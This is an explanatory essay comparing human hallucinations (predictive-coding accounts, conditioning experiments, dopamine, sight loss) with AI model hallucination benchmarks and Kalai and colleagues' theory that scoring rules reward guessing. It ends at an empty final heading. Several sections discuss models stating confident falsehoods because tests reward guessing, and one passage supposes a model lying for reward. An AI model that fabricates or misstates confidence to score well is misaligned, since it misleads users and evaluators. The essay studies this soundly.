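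A model can also pass the rephrasing test by luck. If the answer to a question is a month and the model picks one at random each time, it has a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten tries and a 93% chance in thirty. One right answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion", which is supposed to show that the knowledge was accessible. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable, but this rules out hints, not luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the variants and Llama on 13%. That is good evidence of knowledge if the answer is an obscure surname, but weak evidence if there are only a few possible answers.

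When a model writes fiction, such as a story about a king of Atlantis, the false sentences aren't hallucinations because the model doesn't present them as true.

Outdated facts and myths fit the definition of a model hallucination, since they are false and the model may state them without expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues list missing recent information as a cause of confabulation. But something in the training text accounts for these errors. A sailor who comes home after six months without news and names the wrong prime minister has an ordinary false belief rather than a hallucination, as does someone who repeats a popular misconception. This is a good reason to treat learned falsehoods separately, as Farquhar and colleagues do, when asking how far the human comparison holds.

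A definition based on behaviour alone can't exclude lies. A person who pretends to hear voices isn't hallucinating, however convincing the report. Yet such a definition would label a model's false answer a "semantic illusion" even if the model gave it in pursuit of a reward and answers correctly under another instruction. To tell a lie from a hallucination, researchers need evidence about why the model gave the false answer.

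### How often current models hallucinate

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In October 2026, their company, Artificial Analysis, released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy.

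The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The bottom of this fraction therefore includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, but leaves out right answers. In the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a main score of 46. It must therefore have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, from which it follows that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. The remaining percentages follow from these:

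| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 36% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers together | 24% | 7% |

So Claude Fable 5.1 hallucinated on 22% of the questions, but its hallucination rate was 69%, and both figures are accurate. The first is how often a user asking these questions would get a false answer. The second is how often the model gave a false answer when it didn't give the right one. A reader who mistook the second figure for a share of all answers would think the model gave false answers more than three times as often as it did.

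A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

Even so, the best models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Jackson and colleagues reported a best main score of 4.8, with only three models above zero. By November 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the best main score was 54 on the harder questions.

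Another widely used test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18 (the answer is 25). It grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions it gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. The score can hide large differences in hallucination. A model that attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 600 right scores 60%, as does a model that attempts 500 and gets 450 right, but the first gives 400 wrong answers and the second gives 50.

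It isn't always clear whether a model has attempted a question. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The correct answer was 7, but the model responded that the series never gives an exact number. Haas and colleagues built their test from an earlier one by OpenAI, whose automatic grader was inconsistent about whether to count such responses as attempts. The model's response looks like a refusal, but if the series does give the number, it is also a confident false claim.

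Both tests favour difficult questions, so their rates are probably higher than in everyday use, especially when a chatbot can search the web. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the second test, and until August 2026 it asked the questions without added instructions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI now adds an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the new instruction they declined under 1%. The new scores compare the models' knowledge more fairly, but they don't measure hallucination, because a model that is asked to guess isn't presenting its answer as true.

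## How expectation can outweigh the senses

According to the strong-prior account, people hallucinate when expectation counts for too much in perception and sensory evidence for too little. Buck and colleagues write the combination of the two as a sum:

$$\text{logit}(\text{percept}) = \text{logit}(\text{prior}) + \text{logit}(\text{evidence})$$

This is Bayes' rule for a question with two possible answers, such as whether there was a tone. The evidence is the probability of a tone based on the sound alone, and the percept is the probability after combining that evidence with the prior. Suppose the sound is mostly like plain noise, so the evidence is 0.2. A prior of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so the percept stays at 0.20. A prior of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.20, which outweighs the evidence's logit of −1.39 and raises the percept to 0.69.

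A percept of 0.69 isn't necessarily a mistake. If nine trials in ten contain a tone, it is the right estimate. Expectation misleads people when it is wrong, or when it has more weight than its reliability justifies. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, express reliability as precision, which is one divided by the variance. In the update rule for predictive coding, the weight on a prediction error is then

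$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{precision of evidence}}{\text{precision of evidence} + \text{precision of prior}}$$

If the evidence has a precision of 4 and the prior has a precision of 1, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate moves most of the way towards the sensory signal. The weight drops to 0.2 if either the precision of the prior rises to 16 or the precision of the evidence falls to 0.25. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes how a person can hear a voice through either too much confidence that someone will speak or too little confidence in the silence. An experiment that finds an imbalance doesn't necessarily show which of the two caused it.

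### Hearing a tone after seeing a checkerboard

One way to test the account is to give people a new expectation and see whether they start to perceive what they expect. In the 1940s the psychologist D. G. Ellson repeatedly paired a light with a tone, after which some people reported hearing the tone when only the light came on. Psychologists call such reports conditioned hallucinations. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments whose results range from no effect to at least one conditioned hallucination in up to 95% of participants.

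The best-known modern version is by Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They compared four groups: 15 people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who didn't, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 with neither voices nor a diagnosis. On each trial, participants saw a checkerboard and pressed a button to say whether a tone had come with it, holding the button down longer to show more confidence. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tones changed. Early on, most trials had a tone just loud enough to detect. Later, more and more trials had a fainter tone or none.

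All four groups sometimes reported tones that hadn't played, but people who heard voices in daily life did so far more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis (p < 0.0001). PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That’s Teaching Scientists About Perception* reports a fivefold difference and says voice-hearers were 25–30% more confident. The groups differed only on trials with no tone or a very faint one. The strong-prior account predicts this pattern because expectation should have little effect when a tone is clear.

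Powers and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the answers. It estimates each person's changing beliefs about whether a tone is present, how closely tones go with checkerboards, and how quickly that relationship is changing. It also estimates ν, the weight of the prior relative to the evidence, so the two count equally when ν is 1. As a simple illustration, the weighted average of a prior of 0.8 and evidence of 0.2 is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.65 when ν is 3. The fitted ν was higher in voice-hearers than in other participants, again regardless of diagnosis.

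Heavy reliance on expectation was associated with hearing voices, but failure to update those expectations was associated with psychotic illness. Participants with an illness, including those who heard no voices, were slow to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was breaking down. Scientific American, which describes the voice-hearers without an illness as psychics, reports that they revised their belief about the link as the silent trials accumulated.

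Some participants may still have said "yes" without hearing anything. Fry and colleagues describe an early experimenter who told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged faint colours accurately. Conditioned hallucinations were more common than in a similar experiment without the threat, but nobody could tell whether perception had changed or just willingness to report. Powers and colleagues have two replies. In brain scans, regions that responded to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. And in the fitted model, the groups differed in how they weighed the evidence but not in how noisily they turned beliefs into answers. The model result doesn't rule out a steady leaning towards "yes", which is different from noisy answering. The scans are the better reply, although imagining a sound can also engage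 auditory regions.

### Degraded speech and spiders

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the account needs to be more specific about which expectations people rely on. In the first experiment of *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), 92 healthy people listened online to 50 one-syllable words degraded by computer and 50 unintelligible sounds made by swapping the high and low frequencies of other words. They heard each item five times, more clearly each time. At the greatest clarity, people who scored high on a questionnaire about unusual perceptions were worse at telling words from non-words, with a sensitivity of 1.57 compared with 1.88 for low scorers (0 is chance). They also leaned towards reporting a word, while low scorers leaned neither way. This bias fits a strong expectation of speech,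 but the lower sensitivity suggests that their sensory evidence may have been poorer as well.

The second experiment, with 98 people, compared expectations from different sources. Every trial began with a badly degraded word. Participants then either typed their own guess or saw a word on the screen, which they were told was a speech-recognition program's guess. Next, they heard a word five times with increasing clarity. The software sometimes synthesised and played the word a participant had typed, so that some of the participants' own guesses would be correct.

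When the guess was wrong, people more prone to hallucinations stuck to it more closely, but only if it was their own. Wrong words on the screen influenced them no more than they influenced other people, and correct words helped them less. They seem to trust their own guesses too much and information from others too little, rather than favoring expectation over evidence in general. This could also make a hallucination hard to correct.

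But the effect was small. Batkovskyte and colleagues scored each answer from −1 (identical to the guess) to 1 (identical to the sound). A difference of 60 points on the questionnaire, about one standard deviation, was associated with a shift of only about 0.04 towards the person's own wrong guess. People who have just typed an answer may also repeat it to be consistent. Proneness to delusions was associated with a similar pattern, so the finding may not be specific to hallucinations.

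The other study concerns threat. Some theorists have proposed that people learn threatening expectations quickly and unlearn them slowly, which might explain why voices are so often hostile and why hallucinations can follow trauma. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) repeated the checkerboard experiment online with 447 people, of whom 218 saw pictures of spiders and 229 saw pictures of flowers. Overall, spiders produced no more conditioned hallucinations than flowers. Among people who saw spiders, those with a stronger phobia appeared to report more absent tones in the early and middle blocks, but fewer towards the end. They seemed to both learn and drop the association faster, contrary to the proposal that threatening expectations are unlearned slowly. Martin and colleagues thought of this explanation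 after seeing the results, and the statistical evidence for the basic pattern was borderline (p = 0.0498). The spiders were also only a cue for a neutral tone, whereas with a hostile voice, what the person hears is itself threatening.

The same data support the strong-prior account more directly. People more prone to hallucinations more often reported hearing tones that weren't played, and with more confidence, and their priors had more weight in the fitted model. A one-standard-deviation difference in proneness was associated with a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations in that weight. Anxious people reported fewer absent tones and relied more on the sensory evidence. The link between hallucination and strong priors therefore holds in a large general sample, but it is much too weak to predict who will hallucinate.

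### Dopamine and the weight of expectation

Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is the leading candidate for what sets the weight the brain gives to expectation. It is thought to do this in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Buck and colleagues report that brain imaging in people links higher dopamine function in the striatum to more intense psychotic symptoms, including hallucinations. They also report that drugs that raise dopamine can bring on such symptoms, and drugs that block its receptors relieve them. Sterzer and colleagues describe an experiment that connects dopamine to expectation itself. Among patients with schizophrenia, those with worse hallucinations gave more weight to prior expectations when judging sounds. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, induced the same bias, and the size of the bias closely followed the amount of dopamine released in the striatum.

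Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, gave people and mice similar listening tasks to find out whether dopamine causes false perceptions. Half the trials had a tone hidden in noise. People pressed one of two buttons and rated their confidence on a slider. Mice poked their noses into one of two ports and then waited for a reward. The researchers judged a mouse's confidence by how long it was willing to wait. People who reported more hallucinations in daily life more often reported a tone with confidence when there was none. Mice made more of these confident false alarms after a dose of ketamine, which can make people hallucinate, and when they had more reason to expect a tone.

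The researchers also measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In both, a rise before the sound began predicted a confident false alarm. Dopamine in the lower front part (the ventral striatum) tracked the mouse's expectation of a reward, while dopamine in the rear part (the tail) more closely tracked its expectation of a tone. When Schmack and colleagues used light to trigger extra dopamine release in the tail, the mice made confident false alarms more often. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, reversed the effect.

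This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed dopamine levels and false alarms followed. A mouse can't report what it heard, and a long wait shows only that it expected a reward. But the researchers stimulated the part of the striatum where dopamine seemed to reflect perceptual expectation, so the false alarms are less likely to be an effect of reward alone.

Dopamine can't be the only route to hallucination. Buck and colleagues think excess dopamine in the striatum is probably sufficient but not necessary for hallucinations. *Pharmacology of Hallucinations* distinguishes three kinds of drug that cause them: stimulants such as amphetamine act through dopamine, ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, and LSD stimulates a receptor for serotonin. These different chemical changes might all produce the same imbalance between expectation and evidence, or they might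 cause hallucinations in different ways.

### Weak priors, false importance and circular inference

For years, many predictive theories of psychosis attributed hallucinations to expectations, or priors, that were too weak. In this view, which Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account, the brain trusts incoming signals too much, so random fluctuations seem to need explaining. For example, the brain normally uses a predictive signal called corollary discharge to dampen the activity that inner speech produces in the auditory cortex. If that signal is too weak, the inner speech may seem to come from another speaker.

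Some evidence also supports weak priors. People with psychosis are less susceptible to some visual illusions that depend on prior expectations. Among patients with schizophrenia, those with more severe hallucinations are worse at dampening the sensation of a predictable touch. But the finding about illusions concerns psychosis in general, so it has less bearing on hallucinations than the experiments that compare people who do and don't hear voices.

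Sterzer and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right about different levels of the brain's processing. Priors about simple features of a sound might be weak while priors about words and meanings are strong. A noisy signal in the auditory cortex would then get through without being dampened, and a strong expectation of speech would turn it into a voice. Batkovskyte and colleagues' results fit this reasonably well, since the people prone to hallucinations were worse at detecting speech but held on to their own guesses about words. But a theory that can weight priors separately at every level can fit almost any result after the fact, and Sterzer and colleagues warn that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use.

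The aberrant-salience account starts with importance instead of expectation. Dopamine helps mark events as worth attention, so an excess could make a passing car or a stranger's cough seem significant. This gives a natural explanation of delusions as attempts to make sense of that feeling. It is less clear why a false sense of importance would make someone hear a voice. One proposal is that excess dopamine distorts learning about rewards, which then distorts perception.

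Nour and Nour describe circular inference as the brain mistaking its own predictions for new input, so that it counts the expectation more than once. Suppose the prior probability of a voice is 0.7 and the sensory evidence alone would put it at 0.2. Combined correctly, they give 0.37, so there is probably no voice. If the brain then counts the prediction again as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 0.58, and after another round it is 0.76. A moderate expectation can therefore have the effect of a very strong one. Someone who reported many absent tones for this reason would look much like someone with a strong prior, at least in a simple detection task.

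### Which versions lead to confident false alarms

Because the verbal theories are hard to tell apart, Buck and colleagues turned some of them into simulated listeners, each with a sensory expectation and a reward expectation. In their example, someone seems to hear their name in a noisy subway station. The sensory expectation is how likely it is that anyone called. The reward expectation is how desirable it would be to conclude that someone did, perhaps because the person hopes to meet a friend. The sensory expectation is the prior in the formula for the percept, while the reward expectation affects only the answer and the confidence in it.

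The listeners learn from each trial. Their sensory expectation shifts according to whether there was a tone, and their reward expectation shifts according to whether the answer was rewarded. Each expectation has its own learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Buck and colleagues altered the listeners in ways that excess dopamine might plausibly cause, then checked for a stronger leaning towards "yes" and more confidence in false alarms, both of which reliably accompany hallucinations in people.

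| Change to the simulated listener | Leans more towards "yes"? | More confident in false alarms? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisier sensory signal | No | Yes |
| Faster learning about tones or rewards | No | Yes |
| Slower learning about tones or rewards | No | No |
| High initial expectation of a tone, with slow sensory learning | Yes | Yes |
| High initial expectation of reward for "yes", with slow reward learning | Yes | Yes |
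| Learns more from tones than from their absence | Yes | Yes |
| Learns more from rewards than from missing ones | No | Yes |
| Learns fastest when a tone comes with a reward | Yes | Yes |

Slow learning is one way to express a strong prior, because a slow learner holds on to existing beliefs. It isn't enough by itself if the listener starts out with no preference, because a prior of 0.5 contributes nothing to the percept, however long the listener keeps it. A high starting expectation isn't enough either if learning is normal. Suppose a listener starts with an expectation of 0.9, half the trials have a tone, and each trial on average closes a tenth of the gap between the expectation and the actual rate. After 20 trials the expectation is down to about 0.55. If each trial closes only a hundredth of the gap, it is still about 0.83. So the strong-prior account seems to need both a high expectation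 that people bring with them and a failure to correct it.

Learning more from tones than from silence also works, because it creates a false expectation during the task. If tones have three times the effect of silences, the expectation of a tone drifts towards about 0.75 even though tones occur only half the time. Learning more from rewards than from their absence, the usual mathematical version of aberrant salience, does not work. A rewarded "no" strengthens "no" just as a rewarded "yes" strengthens "yes", so the listener becomes surer of its answers without favouring "yes". This counts against that version of aberrant salience but not every version, since a similar one in the last row of the table, in which rewards affect learning about tones, does work.

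Passing the test shows only that a version is worth investigating. The version with a high expectation of reward passes even though that expectation never changes the percept. Buck and colleagues also found that standard experiments do poorly at distinguishing the versions that pass, because accurate answers are usually the ones rewarded. They propose independently varying how often tones play and how much a "yes" is rewarded. A listener who expects rewards should then respond to changes in the reward, and one who expects tones should respond to changes in how often they play.

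### Hallucinating after losing sight

The experiments so far used faint sounds and people with working senses, but in Charles Bonnet syndrome, people hallucinate because they have lost some or all of their sight. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) recounts the original case from 1760. Charles Lullin, the grandfather of the naturalist Charles Bonnet, was 89 and had had cataract surgery when he began to see men, women, birds and buildings of various sizes. He knew they weren't real, but up to 60% of patients are confused about this at first, especially when the hallucination suits its surroundings.

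Altieri and Battaglini cite a pooled estimate that about 10% of eye patients have the syndrome, rising to about 25% in vision rehabilitation clinics. The images are often sharp even though the person's remaining sight is blurred, and they tend to appear in the damaged part of the visual field. People with healthy eyes can also hallucinate when no light reaches them. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 sighted people wore blindfolds for five days. Ten hallucinated, most starting within the first day, and their hallucinations ranged from spots of light to faces and landscapes.

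The strong-prior account does not fully explain why people hallucinate after losing sensory input, even though only the prior remains. In the formula, an absence of evidence corresponds to 0.5, which has a logit of zero, so the percept equals the prior. If the prior probability of a costumed stranger in the living room is 0.01, the percept is also 0.01. Losing the input should therefore leave people unsure what is in front of them, not make them see something improbable.

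Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, proposed a mechanism that could explain how people hallucinate after losing their sight. Neurons tend to keep their average activity near a set level, and become more excitable if their input falls. This regulation, called homeostasis, is normally useful, but after a loss of sight it might make the visual cortex so excitable that it starts producing images by itself.

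They tested the idea in a deep Boltzmann machine, an artificial neural network made of layers of units that switch on and off partly by chance. The lowest layer represents the pixels of an image, and higher layers learn to represent patterns in the layers below. Signals pass both up and down, so the network can recognise an image from its pixels and can also generate one from its higher layers. The probability p that a unit switches on is given by

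$$\text{logit}(p) = b + \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where each s is 1 if a connected unit is on and 0 if it is off, each w is the strength of that connection, and b is the unit's baseline excitability.

Reichert and colleagues trained the network on simple black-and-white images, then removed or degraded its input and let the units adjust their excitability to restore their usual activity. This adjustment helped the network keep its internal representations when the input was degraded, but it went too far when the input was removed, and the higher layers settled into patterns that represented objects. The researchers identified the objects by running the patterns back down through a copy of the network to produce an image.

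The equation for a unit has the same form as the one for the percept. Raising b increases the sum whatever the input is, and the effect can be large. Adding 5 to the logit of an event with a probability of 0.01 raises that probability to about 0.60. In this respect, the hallucination comes from a change that makes certain representations far too easy to activate, not from a reasonable expectation alone.

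The simulation reproduced the delay that often separates loss of sight from the first hallucination, because homeostasis takes time. It also reproduced hallucinations confined to the damaged part of the visual field. Reichert and colleagues then added acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, to control the balance between signals from the senses and signals generated internally. Too little acetylcholine would favour the internal signals, which might help explain why patients often hallucinate when drowsy.

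A network trained on small black-and-white shapes can show that the mechanism could work, but not that it operates in patients. Altieri and Battaglini point out that most people who lose their sight never develop the syndrome, and people who develop it hallucinate only occasionally, although their loss of input is constant. They also cite a study that compared patients with other visually impaired people and found no consistent difference in the brain chemicals that excite and inhibit neurons, at least when the patients were not hallucinating. They conclude that loss of input makes the visual system vulnerable but does not determine when a person will hallucinate or what they will see.

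## Why training leads models to state falsehoods

A language model answering from its parameters has no sensory input for expectations to override, so its errors need a different explanation from a person's hearing a false tone or seeing a phantom figure. The best-developed explanation, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), begins with an example. In May 2025, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

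The same four researchers published the final version of their explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining by itself pushes a model towards inventing dates like these, and that the usual scoring methods then reward it for continuing to guess.

### From writing statements to sorting them

The argument converts a question about writing into a question about sorting. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to mark each item as valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. One simply counts a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's performance on the test limits how truthful its own writing can be:

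$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold for the test is 1/|E|.
- δ compares the model with the source of its training text. Take all the texts above the threshold and add up their probabilities, first according to the model and then according to the source. δ is the difference between the two totals.

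Suppose a model writes only birthday statements about 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and its training text left out 200 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of the 800 birthdays it has learned. It has no information about the other 200, so for each of those people it spreads the 1 in 1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1 in 365,000, which is just under the threshold.

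On the test, this model rejects every false statement and accepts the 800 true ones it has learned, but it wrongly rejects the true statements about the other 200 people. These make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The texts above the threshold have a total probability of 0.8 under both the model and the source, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 0.2 − 0.003 − 0, or about 0.197. The actual error rate is 0.199, because the model writes about one of the 200 people a fifth of the time and gets the date wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

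The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. The model outputs each falsehood above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because |E| falsehoods share half of it equally. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. Below the threshold, the sorting errors are true statements that the model rejects. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the source does. True statements can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to falsehoods.

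The model in the example has no strong prior about any of the missing birthdays. It gives every date the same tiny probability and then outputs one of them. This is close to the opposite of what the strong-prior account describes in people.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and a model trained on text with mistakes would probably do worse. The theorem doesn't depend on the transformer design, or even on predicting one word at a time.

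The most important assumption is that δ is small. Suppose the model in the example wrote "I don't know" for each of the 200 missing people. It would never state a falsehood. But the source never produces "I don't know", so the texts above the threshold would have a total probability of 1 under the model and 0.8 under the source. δ would then be 0.2, and the bound would drop to about zero. A model can therefore avoid the bound by abstaining, but only by imitating its training text less accurately.

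Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ isn't zero, the model could reduce its average penalty by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, and any reasonably flexible model will learn to make such a simple adjustment. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Here, calibration refers to how well the model matches a body of text. The term usually refers to how well confidence in answers matches how often they are right, and a model that abstains whenever it is unsure could do very well by that standard.

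The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, before they are trained as assistants. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred or correct answers. Post-training can move a model away from its training text, so the theorem can't by itself explain why finished chatbots still invent things.

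### Facts that appear only once

Predicting an error rate requires knowing how many facts the training text left out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next thing drawn will be new. Suppose 1,600 mentions of birthdays fall at random on 1,000 people. On average, about 323 people get exactly one mention and about 202 get none. The single mentions make up about 20% of the sample, which matches the share of people with no mention.

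They derive from this that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. Country capitals all appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

A model can correctly state birthdays that appear only once in its training text. The proof by Kalai and colleagues includes a learning procedure that memorises every birthday in the text, even those mentioned once, and fills in the missing ones with random dates. Its error rate is still about 20%. The facts seen once matter only because they indicate how many facts the training text left out. Since the text contains no information about a missing birthday, the proof can treat the true date as if it were chosen at random after training. No method of sorting true dates from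 false ones could then beat chance for those birthdays.

The exact version of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and the second term uses the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday). With sr at 0.2 and δ at 0, the bound is 0.18 for 100 million examples but only 0.08 for a million. So "at least about 20%" is a fair summary only when N is very large.

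The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another, and that people ask about them in the same proportions as they appear in training. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but book and article references don't, because authors, libraries and other articles mention the same publication repeatedly. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is a poor fit for the task, which can cause errors however often a fact appears. Their preprint gives a clearer example of poor fit. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

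### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't learned, and it does reduce hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the way developers and researchers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

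If c is the probability that an answer is right and L is the number of points a wrong answer costs, then answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1 - c)L$$

and abstaining scores 0. Answering is better when c is greater than L/(1 + L). A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the first two rules below and abstain under the last two:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
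| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing a random birthday is better than giving no answer, since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A listener who thinks there was probably no tone, but says "yes" because the rewards favor that answer, is in much the same position.

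Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades conversations on a ten-point scale. Under its suggested scoring, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so it too may score a made-up answer above "I don't know".

One comparison shows how much plain accuracy can hide. The researchers put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to two of OpenAI's models. They asked the questions first without any scoring rule, and then with an instruction that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

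| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule stated: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| No rule stated: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No rule stated: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It then guesses on nearly all of the questions it had previously declined, which raises its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of those guesses is right, so declining was sensible.

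This explanation is weak on how leaderboards affect models, since a leaderboard's scoring rule can't change a model directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores when choosing data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, but they don't test whether a different leaderboard would have led to different models. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which can penalise errors in its own training whatever public tests reward. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, which shows that the incentive isn't decisive. The argument is stronger for post-training that rewards right answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, because there the scoring rule shapes the model directly.

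### An experiment with hidden and stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. They tried a simple method for reducing hallucination on four leading models of early 2026. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and responds "I don't know" otherwise.

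The models received the SimpleQA questions in two versions, one with no mention of scoring and one that gave the scoring rule with each question. The arrows in the table show the change when the researchers added the consistency check. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, rule hidden | Wrong, rule hidden | Score, stated rule with no penalty | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
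| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was hidden, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

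Abstaining can't help under the stated rule with no penalty, so the researchers changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers. This version never abstains, so it avoids the loss of accuracy almost by design, and its improvement is less impressive than it looks. The experiment does show that a model can adapt to a rule it has been told, so its developers no longer have to choose between high accuracy and few errors. Stating the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 before the researchers added any check.

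The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore helps only as far as the model can estimate its chance of being right.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

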